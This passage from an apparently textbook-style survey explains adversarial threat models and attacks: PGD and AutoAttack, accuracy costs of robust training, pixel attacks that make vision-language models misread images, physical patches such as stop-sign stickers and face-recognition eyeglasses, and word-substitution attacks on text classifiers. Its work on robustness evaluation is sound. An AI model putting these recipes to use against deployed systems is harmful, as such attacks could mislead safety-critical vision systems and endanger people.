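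If a value on the 0–255 scale was 100 in the original and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. Say it has reached 107 after a few steps. With a positive slope and a step size of 2, it moves to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the value moves to 106, which needs no correction. A value that started at 3 must stay between 0 and 11, because it can't go below 0, which is black.

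Projection works differently for the other norms because the values share a budget. In L2, ignoring the limits at black and white, the attacker scales down the whole change. A change of length 0.6 under a budget of 0.5 is multiplied by 5/6. In L1, she subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero. Changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 under a budget of 0.6 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The smallest changes disappear first, which is another reason L1 attacks are concentrated.

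Projecting during the search is important. Shirian and colleagues also ran an L1 attack without their cap and trimmed the result afterwards. This lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with enforcing the cap at every step, because a finished attack can't use the trimmed budget elsewhere.

PGD can still get stuck on a local peak. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that a rare and much higher peak could still exist in the ball.

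They also used PGD for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The resulting model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The last figure, usually rounded to 46%, was a landmark in 2017. The model and the ball were the same in every test, so the ten-point drop between the one-step attack and twenty steps of PGD was entirely due to the more thorough search.

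### AutoAttack and the trouble with weak attacks

An evaluation can overstate robustness if the attack takes too few steps. It can also do so if the defence masks gradients, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient to follow but does not remove the inputs that fool the model. Goodfellow notes that such a defence often still fails against adversarial examples made for a different model. In a related failure, Mądry and colleagues found that models trained only on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle those particular images but had no robustness to PGD.

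Researchers used to choose their own attacks and settings, and so could easily pick a search that happened to fail on their defence. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss. The other compares the model's score for the correct class with its scores for rival classes, which helps when the model is so confident that the ordinary loss is nearly flat.
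- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square, which alters square areas at random and keeps the alterations that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. This can give a lower accuracy than any single attack does. If one attack fools the model on the first and second of ten images and another fools it on the second and third, each alone leaves 80% accuracy, but together they leave 70%.

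*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a small network trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training. FAB and Square found no errors that the two PGD versions had missed, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But readers should check which of AutoAttack's attacks a paper ran. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) presents results as AutoAttack but uses only the two PGD versions.

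AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because standard attacks can miss adversarial examples. In the L1 experiments, for example, an L1 version of the self-adjusting PGD succeeded 63.5% of the time on one ImageNet model without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. This is a case of hardness inversion, since the uncapped attack had a larger set of allowed perturbations and should have succeeded at least as often. Shirian and colleagues also attribute this inversion to the search.

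### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and excludes defences that merely make gradients useless. Its tables show how accurate each robust model is on unaltered images, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models.

The two right-hand columns of the table give the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points. The first compares each robust model with the best ordinary model for that dataset, and the second with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

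| Category | Models | Most robust model: unaltered / attacked | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of at most 8/255 has risen from 46% to 75% since 2017, though the newer figure comes from AutoAttack, a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. The most robust model misclassifies about thirteen times as many unaltered images as the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% of them right. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in a hundred classes instead of ten, the most robust model fails on more than half of images under changes of the same size.

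The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may also have a better design or more training data. The comparison with similar designs is fairer but less precise, because for about half of the models Bunzel could not find a published figure for the exact design and used one for a related design. Among exact matches, the average loss is 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the category.

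Bunzel attributes the smaller loss in the L2 category to a weaker threat. This reasonably describes the results, but it does not follow from the sets of allowed perturbations, since neither CIFAR-10 ball contains the other.

Goodfellow's rule for when a defence is worth having applies to these figures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the ordinary model on unaltered images. If attackers could always fool the ordinary model, the robust model would be 75.28 points more accurate on attacked images. The robust model is then the better choice when more than 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%, of inputs come from attackers. The same calculation gives about 16% for ImageNet. Both percentages assume that the attackers stay inside the ball.

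The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel, and the datasets have stayed the same for years. Recent papers still use the same perturbation budget, but often with smaller networks. The 50.45% from the low-compute training method is good for a smaller network but well below the record.

### Models that read both images and text

Researchers now use the same norm balls to test vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes with the question. The attacker usually leaves the question unchanged and perturbs the image within an L∞ ball. To cause a wrong answer, she uses PGD to lower the probability of each word in a correct one.

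Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA this way. LLaVA is an open model whose vision encoder comes from an earlier system called CLIP. They scored its captions by similarity to human-written ones. The average score fell from 100.3 on unaltered images to 9.6 at 4/255 and 5.1 at 8/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also describes LLaVA with the original encoder as failing almost completely at 8/255.

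Replacing the encoder with FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, seemed to help a lot against an attack that used only one correct caption per image. The caption score at 8/255 was 39.0. When Malik and colleagues ran a stronger attack that used several correct captions, and repeated it at higher numerical precision on the images that resisted it, the score fell to 13.0. An encoder adversarially trained on a much larger scale scored 41.6 under the stronger attack. The researchers also found that adding random noise to each image protected the original LLaVA surprisingly well, even against an attacker who knew about the noise in general terms, but not against one who knew everything about the defence.

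Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make a model mistake one thing for another, such as a dog for a cat. Researchers had rarely tested such attacks below 4/255, and existing methods had limited success at or below that budget, so models looked fairly safe there. The new attack changes the picture of the dog until each vector from the encoder resembles the vector at the same position for a picture of a cat. It writes each change as ε times a function that always lies between −1 and 1, so it needs no projection to stay within the budget.

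An attack counted as a success only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. Across 469 image pairs, the attack on the open model Qwen3-VL succeeded 8.7% of the time at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. An attack that directly targeted the model's words levelled off at around 24%. Many failed attacks still produced misleading answers, because the model often described a scene that mixed the two images.

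On video, the new attack succeeded in 35.9% of 128 pairs at a budget of 1/255. At that budget, each value could stay the same or move by one step, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit file can record, so this norm ball is the most likely to capture invisible change. The video and image pairs came from different collections, so the comparison does not show that video is easier to attack in general.

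The success rates depend on another language model's judgement of the answers, which the researchers did not check against people's. The attack also did not work on LLaVA within the allowed number of steps. More importantly, the attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to give it the exact pixel values. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the changes would survive compression or work on a different model. Earlier attacks mostly used 8/255 or 16/255 because they had to transfer to models whose parameters the attacker could not see. The size of change an attack needs therefore depends on what the attacker knows and how the image reaches the model. A result at 1/255 applies mainly to open models that receive files directly. An attacker who has to work through a camera needs changes that are much easier to see.

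## Patch regions for large changes in one place

An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't edit the camera's file has nearly the opposite powers to an attacker in a norm ball. She can change a few pixels completely but can't change the rest. A patch set models this by requiring the image to equal the original x outside a region R and letting the pixels inside R take any value. The attacker picks R from a collection of allowed regions.

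To write this as a formula, let a mask m be an array with a 1 for every pixel value inside the region and a 0 for every value outside it. If 𝓜 is the collection of masks the attacker may choose from, then

$$S(x)=\{(1-m)\odot x+m\odot z:\ m\in\mathcal{M},\ z\in[0,1]^d\},$$

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry and z supplies the new pixels. Suppose the image is a row of five grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the patch is two pixels wide. The attacker chooses the mask (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and fills the gap with black and white. The result is 0.2, 0, 1, 0.8, 1.0. The patch could start at any of four pixels, so 𝓜 contains four masks. There is no budget ε, because the size of the region is what limits the attacker.

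*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines the set this way. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) uses the same set but swaps the ones and zeros, which can confuse readers comparing the two papers.

### What the set is meant to capture

Robustness to patches matters mostly for systems with cameras. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on object detectors, argues that an attacker usually can't make a small change to every pixel that reaches a webcam or a self-driving car. But she may be able to place a printed object in front of the camera.

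She may also have no reason to hide it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch* that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that someone who notices a strange sticker may take it for art. Their attacker also doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture, so one person could compute a patch and post it online for others to print.

Other attackers do have to avoid attention. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, put the pattern on eyeglass frames so that a person could fool face recognition without making onlookers suspicious. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed road-sign stickers that resemble graffiti, which most people ignore. A set that allows any pixel values in the patch is too broad for these attackers because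 it includes many patterns that would look suspicious.

Brown and colleagues tried a compromise in which the patch has to stay close to a chosen design, such as a tie-dye pattern. This limits the patch to a norm ball around the design, in addition to the usual limit on where it can change the image. But *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that the plain patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions, while a disguised patch had to cover about 35%.

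### Choices to fix before testing

Two papers can both report robustness to patches and mean different things by it. Anyone who defines a patch set has to settle at least these points:

- How large is the patch? Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, follow earlier work in using 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels for ImageNet, and 0.4% and 2.4% for CIFAR-10. On a 32 × 32 image, 0.4% is a 2 × 2 square and 2.4% is a 5 × 5 square.
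- What shape is it? Papers that prove robustness mostly use squares or rectangles, which keep the list of masks short. Eyeglass frames need a different mask.
- How many patches are there? Jacob and colleagues describe a single patch as the popular choice. But when *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared several attacks on traffic signs, the strongest used multiple stickers.
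- Who chooses the position? It may be fixed, random or up to the attacker.
- Does the attacker make a new patch for each image, or must one patch work on all of them?
- May the patch cover the object? Karmon and colleagues put theirs near the corners to leave the main object visible. Eykholt and colleagues had to put theirs on the sign, because an attacker can't control the background behind it.

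Covering part of an object can cause errors even without a specially designed pattern. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, blanked out a 9 × 9 square on 32 × 32 images of signs. An ordinary network had an error rate of about 3% when the square was at the border and 50–59% when it was over the centre, where it can hide the digits that distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80.

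Requiring one patch for all images, known as a universal patch, leaves S(x) unchanged but forces the attacker to commit before she sees the image. Write L(x, p) for the model's loss on image x with patch p. Then

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_x[L(x,p)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p L(x,p)\big].$$

The left side is the best an attacker can do with one universal patch, and the right side is the best an attacker can do with a separate patch for each image. Suppose one patch fools the model only on a photo of a dog, and another only on a photo of a boat. An attacker who can switch patches succeeds on both photos, but an attacker limited to one of these patches succeeds on only one. A model's accuracy against universal patches therefore doesn't measure its worst-case accuracy in the patch set.

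Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single pixel was enough to fool a network on most CIFAR-10 images. That attacker chose the pixel separately for each image and accepted any wrong label. A universal patch that has to produce one particular label needs far more space.

Random positions also weaken the attacker. Saxena and colleagues optimized a patch for each image and placed it at one random location. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 76.1% for a small network and from 99.2% to 76.6% for a larger one. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image, and an attacker who tried them all would do at least as well. Both accuracies under attack are therefore upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and probably loose ones.

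### How an attacker computes a patch

An attacker who knows the image and the region can run PGD on the pixels inside the mask, with no norm budget. To get a particular wrong label, Karmon and colleagues used each step to raise the score of that class and lower the score of whichever class was currently highest.

Patches made this way are fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel, the network again predicted the original label with high confidence. This makes such patches impractical as physical stickers, because no one can place a sticker that precisely in front of a moving camera.

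The solution is to optimize the patch over many conditions at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation. In Brown and colleagues' version, the attacker looks for the patch

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here ŷ is the label she wants, and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x after she has applied a transformation t to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and pasted it at location l. The average covers random images, transformations and locations. In practice, she approximates it by repeating four steps:

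1. Draw a few images at random, with a location, size and rotation for each.
2. Transform the patch and paste it into each image.
3. Compute how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of the target label, tracing each pasted pixel back to its place in the original patch.
4. Average these results, change the patch a little in the direction that helps and clip its values.

The logarithm favours a reliable patch over one that works very well in only one place. Suppose one patch gives the target label a probability of 0.99 at one of four positions and 0.01 at the other three. Its average log-probability is −3.46, while a patch that reaches 0.6 at all four positions scores −0.51.

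The attacker has to decide which conditions to include. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues varied the brightness by a factor of between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by a factor of between 0.7 and 1.3. They also varied the viewpoint and added camera noise. They recoloured whole 3D-printed objects rather than adding patches, but their results show how well the averaging can work. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended wrong label, in 59% of photographs.

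Athalye and colleagues say their method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range of conditions. A wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. In a patch set, the attacker can already change the pixels inside the patch freely, so making the patch work under more conditions may require a bigger patch.

Printing adds further restrictions. Sharif and colleagues gave each colour c in the pattern a non-printability score,

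$$\mathrm{NPS}(c)=\prod_{q\in P}|c-q|,$$

where P is a set of colours the printer can produce. The score is zero if c is one of them and small if c is close to one. To find P, they printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. The attacker minimizes the total score along with her main objective. Sharif and colleagues also penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels, since cameras capture sharp jumps poorly. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as another random transformation, which works better when a printer's colours vary from one print to the next.

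Eykholt and colleagues also used the printability score, and averaged over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes, because a simulation may miss physical effects. To decide where to put the stickers, they first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with an L1 penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places, and then put the stickers in those places.

### Eyeglasses, toasters and stop signs

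The eyeglass experiments came first. The researchers knew the parameters of the networks they attacked. They printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5% of a face image and cost about $0.22 a pair to print. Three of the researchers wore the frames to test them against two networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression.

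When they only tried to avoid being recognized, they succeeded in at least 80% of photographs. One of them, who had worn glasses in his training photographs, could not fool the smaller network until he switched to larger frames that covered 10% of the image. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. The last column of the table counts only photographs in which the network's confidence also passed a threshold.

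| People the network knows | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The results cover only three wearers and one random target for each network, so they can't give a general success rate, but they do show that the same method can succeed every time for one pair of faces and almost never for another. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) says that later work found the glasses ineffective against state-of-the-art models, though other attacks adopted the techniques that made the glasses robust.

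Brown and colleagues created patches that didn't have to be designed for one person or scene. In their demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested patches digitally on five ImageNet networks, using 400 random images for each patch size. A patch trained on four of the networks could fool the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than the computed patches.

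In the physical demonstration, the sticker worked best within 20 degrees of upright. It also had some effect on a phone app whose model the researchers had not used in training, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not optimized its colours for printing.

Karmon and colleagues studied how small a patch could be, without trying to print it. Their patch was 42 × 42 pixels on a 299 × 299 image, or about 2% of the area. With a separate patch for each image, the network gave the target label in 91% of cases and some wrong label in 98%. These patches are outside the patch set because they contained pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no real image can have.

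They also made universal patches with valid pixel values and placed them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network gave the target label 74.1% of the time and some wrong label 78.9% of the time. When they required at least 90% confidence in the target, the success rate fell to 28.3%. Success also varied widely by target. On images of bananas, the baseball patch succeeded 98% of the time and the volcano patch 6%. A test with a single target label could therefore make the same network look very weak or quite strong, depending on the label.

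The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues think that a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to pick the most prominent object, and that the patch is more prominent to the classifier than any real object. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right answer. Many of these pixels were outside the patch, and in some cases hardly any were inside it. This is evidence against the simplest version of Brown and colleagues' explanation, but it is not decisive, because the pixels that could correct a mistake are not necessarily the ones that caused it.

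Eykholt and colleagues tested whether stickers on a stop sign could keep fooling a classifier as a car approached. They built two classifiers, one for 17 common American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs added. The lab tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove at up to 20 mph along a straight track and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only when the classifier labelled the stop sign as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

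| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | American | 66.67% | not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Only the stickers fit a small patch set, since the poster changes the whole sign. The researchers also cropped each image by hand to match the pictures used to design the attack, which made the classifier's input unusually predictable. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Any wrong answer could be dangerous in a car, and the stickers caused one 90% of the time on the American classifier and every time on the German one.

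A real car also has to find the sign before classifying it. Eykholt and colleagues cite experiments from the same year in which physical attacks on road signs failed against object detectors, which both locate and classify objects. They report that an improved version of their own attack later succeeded against the YOLO detector.

The eyeglass and road-sign experiments are about a decade old. They show that physical patches can work, but they don't measure how often patches would fool a current product. In newer work on traffic signs, *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses the same black and white stickers on different signs, so an attacker wouldn't need a new design for each one. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches and leave physical stickers to future work.

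### Comparison with an L0 ball

Jacob and colleagues describe patches as a special case of the L0 threat model. A 5 × 5 patch changes at most 25 pixels, so every patched image lies in the L0 ball that allows 25 changed pixels (or 75 changed values, if each pixel's three colour values count separately). The ball also contains images in which the 25 changed pixels are arranged in any other way.

On a 32 × 32 image, the top left corner of the patch can be in any of 28 rows and 28 columns, which gives 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The number of ways to choose 25 pixels freely is

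$$\binom{1024}{25}\approx 10^{50}.$$

In both cases, the attacker then chooses the colours. Because the L0 ball contains the patch set, a proof of robustness for the ball also covers the patch. But a model that fails on scattered pixels might still withstand every 5 × 5 patch.

The smaller set usually describes physical attacks better. A sticker covers neighbouring pixels. To reproduce 25 scattered changes, the attacker would need 25 dots, each lined up with one pixel of a camera that may be moving. Blur would also weaken the dots. If the camera replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, an isolated dot contributes only a ninth of the value at its own position. In a 5 × 5 patch, the nine pixels in the middle still depend entirely on colours the attacker chose.

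The small number of positions also helps the defender, because certified defences can cover all 784 with a short list of masks. The number grows quickly if the attacker can use more patches. Two patches of the same size can occupy about 307,000 pairs of positions, not counting the choices for their contents.

Some contiguous changes don't fit in a square patch of the same area. Eyeglass frames, for example, are in one piece but stretch across the face. A model that withstands every square patch covering 6.5% of the image could still fail against them.

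The usual norm balls are a poor substitute for either set. Changing all 75 values in a 5 × 5 patch by 0.5 produces an L2 change of about 4.3, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. The L∞ change is 0.5, about sixteen times the standard 8/255. Good accuracy within those balls therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy against patches.

### From pixels to printed objects

A digital patch set permits any colour and any amount of fine detail, so it contains images that no sticker could produce, since a real pattern has to pass through a printer and a camera. Sharif and colleagues found that printing and scanning a pattern changed each pixel by an average of 22.9, apparently on the 0–255 scale. Their invisible changes to a whole face averaged only 1.7, so the much larger printing errors would have obscured them. A patch can use much stronger colours, but printing still makes it less precise.

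*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* concludes from such errors that accuracy under its digital attacks is a lower bound on accuracy under the same attacks in the physical world. This is plausible for a particular pattern that the attacker has to print. But the bound does not cover every attack a person could make with stickers, because real stickers also produce images outside the digital set.

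A square sticker photographed from the side no longer appears square. If it is rotated 45 degrees within the image, the smallest upright square that contains it has twice its area. A bright sticker can also make a camera reduce its exposure and darken the rest of the picture, which breaks the rule that everything outside the patch region R stays the same.

Distance makes a patch size in pixels hard to interpret. In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance D appears

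$$w=\frac{fW}{D}$$

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Say f is 1,000 and the whole picture is 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. A patch covering 2% of it is about 204 pixels wide. At 5 feet, a sticker 31 centimetres wide would fill that patch. At 40 feet, it would take one almost 2.5 metres wide, which is more than three times the width of the stop sign in the experiments. The same 2% budget thus describes a sticker at one distance and a billboard at another.

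A classifier that receives a cropped and resized sign avoids part of this problem. If the 76-centimetre stop sign exactly fills a 32 × 32 crop, a 5 × 5 patch corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres wide at any distance. But the camera records less detail from farther away, which can weaken the attack. When Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it as a cash machine, the attack succeeded in all eight tests at up to 20 inches, but in only two of six from 24 to 32 inches. Their graffiti stickers did better from farther away, however. They failed in five of the 15 lab tests, and all five failures were at 10 feet or less.

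The threat model for an attacker who prints stickers is better defined by the sticker's size in centimetres and the surfaces she can reach. The tester can then calculate which part of the image the sticker would cover at each likely camera distance and angle. A patch set defined by a percentage of the image's pixels is still useful for comparing defences, but that percentage does not give the size of a real sticker.

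## Substitution sets for rewording a text

An attacker can lighten a pixel by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but she can only keep a word or replace it with another, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the difference. A single replacement can also change the meaning of the whole text, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ask what an adversarial example in text could be if an indistinguishable change is impossible.

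The usual threat model for text allows any rewording that keeps the meaning. This suits the restaurant reviewer, whose readers never see her first draft. Synonyms cover only some of these rewordings, but a computer can list the synonyms for each word and search through the combinations.

A word substitution can keep a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can have this effect. A substitution can also change the meaning but keep the label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) illustrates its method by turning "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". The new sentence is about a different fruit but is just as positive, so it would be a fair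 test of a model that detects sentiment but not of one that sorts reviews by product.

### One list for each position

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give the definition in its simplest form. Let x be a text of n words, x₁ to xₙ. For each position i, S(x, i) is a list of the words the attacker may put there, including the original word. The substitution set is the product of these lists:

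$$S(x)=\{x'_1x'_2\ldots x'_n:\ x'_i\in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Suppose an attacker can reword the review "the film was dull" using the lists {film, movie, picture} for "film" and {dull, boring} for "dull", with no alternatives for the other two words. The attacker chooses from each list independently, so the set contains 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 texts, including the original and "the picture was boring".

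Jia and colleagues compare this set to an L∞ ball, because the attacker can change every word a little. Many attacks also cap the number of changed words, which is closer to an L0 budget. Raina and Gales (2022) explain in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* that it is hard to define a distance between two sequences of words, and that counting edits is the simplest option. But replacing "film" with "movie" then counts the same as replacing "good" with "bad", so preserving the meaning depends mostly on which swaps the lists allow.

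The set grows very quickly with the length of the text. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A text with 32 positions and nine choices at each would have roughly the median number. A computer that tested a billion variants per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ years to test every variant of the median review.

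A cap makes the set much smaller, but still too large to search completely. If each of 100 words has eight alternatives, there are 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, variants. With at most 20 changes, the number is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{20}\binom{100}{j}8^j\approx 6\times10^{38}.$$

### Where the words come from

Alzantot and colleagues built their lists from word vectors, which represent each word as a series of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors, so even opposites such as "good" and "bad" can have similar vectors, because they appear in much the same sentences. The researchers therefore used vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, a method that moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

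To change a word, their attack goes through these steps:

1. Find the eight nearest words in the adjusted vectors.
2. Discard any that are more than 0.5 away in straight-line distance.
3. Put each remaining word into the sentence, and use a language model to score how well it fits there. Keep the best four.
4. Choose the one that most increases the classifier's probability for the wrong label.

The first three steps define what the attacker may do, and the fourth is part of her search. The attack does not change common articles and prepositions. It may change at most 20% of the words in a film review, or 25% in the shorter sentences of a second task.

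Substitutes can also come from a thesaurus. The PWWS attack takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, describes a related method that matches words by their sememes, the smallest units of meaning. The method's developers argued that word vectors and language models suggest many replacements, but that these don't always have the right meaning or relate to the context. But a thesaurus gives several sets of synonyms for a word with several senses, so the attack still has to pick the right set.

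Masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks, are a third source of replacements. The attacks BERT-Attack and BAE use one such model, BERT. Its proposals tend to fit the sentence well, but they can change its meaning. For example, both "excellent" and "terrible" fit the blank in "the service was ___". Singh and colleagues also hide the word and look for replacements that suit the four words on either side. They place no limit on part of speech or similarity of meaning, so their attacker has considerably more freedom than Alzantot's.

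Some attacks also test the whole text. They use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector, and require the vectors of the original and altered texts to point in nearly the same direction. The set of allowed texts is then no longer a simple product of the choices for each word, because two swaps may each pass alone but fail together. The set is still well defined, since a computer can check any altered text against the original.

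These choices affect which texts an attacker can reach. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) ran four attacks with different rules on a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Each attack fooled the model on between 63.9% and 80.7% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and at least one attack succeeded on 96.1% of them. Raina and Gales attribute the gap to differences in the permitted texts, but the attacks also search differently, and some may have missed texts in their own sets that would have fooled the model.

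### Fixed lists and sequential checks

Alzantot's attack swaps words one at a time and checks each swap against the current version of the text, not the original. Jia and colleagues explain that this makes the set hard to define, because one swap can allow or forbid another. Suppose the original contains "a tall building", and the language model rejects "a high building" as too unlikely. If the attacker first changes "building" to "tower", the model may then accept "a high tower".

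The attacker can also change the same word more than once, so a distance limit on each step does not limit the total distance. She might replace "company" with "firm" and then "firm" with "solid". Each step is between near neighbours, but "solid" has nothing to do with a company. To measure how far such chains could extend, Jia and colleagues took a vocabulary of 50,000 words and grouped together all words connected by any chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An actual attack might not get from "good" to "bad", since the language model could block a step or the search might never try it.

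Jia and colleagues solved both problems by computing every list from the original text before the attack starts, and by allowing only one change per position. Let N(xᵢ) be the neighbours of the original word. A neighbour w is on the list if

$$\log P(\text{passage with } w)\ \ge\ \log P(\text{passage with } x_i)-5,$$

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the passage, which includes up to six words on either side. With natural logarithms, the swap may make the passage at most about 148 times less probable. They dropped the cap on the number of changes, so the attacker may replace every word that has an alternative.

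Fixed lists determine exactly which texts are in the set, so researchers can ask about the worst one. But nobody checks combinations of swaps. The language model scores "high" next to "building" even if the attacker also replaces "building", so the set may exclude a good pair of swaps and include a bad one.

The lists can also be short or empty. In the same vocabulary, 24,389 words had no neighbours. A model could therefore score well by relying on words that the attacker can't change. Jia and colleagues noticed a version of this problem with words missing from the vocabulary, such as rare names, and deleted those words from the reviews so that their models couldn't use them.

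Papers that name the same attack may still use different substitution sets. *TextAttack* (2020), a software package that reimplements many published attacks, keeps the sequential checks in its version of Alzantot's attack but forbids changing a word twice. This rules out the chain from "company" to "solid", but "high" still depends on "tower".

### Wrong senses, reversals and broken grammar

A word has the same neighbours whatever sense the author used it in. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Ride" can mean a motorbike, but this phrase came from a review of a film about wartime codebreakers. In Jia and colleagues' examples, "the latest mall fashions" became "the last mall fashions", and "bad cliched writing" became "wicked corny writing". These swaps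 passed the language model's check because it measures whether a phrase is plausible, not whether it keeps the original meaning.

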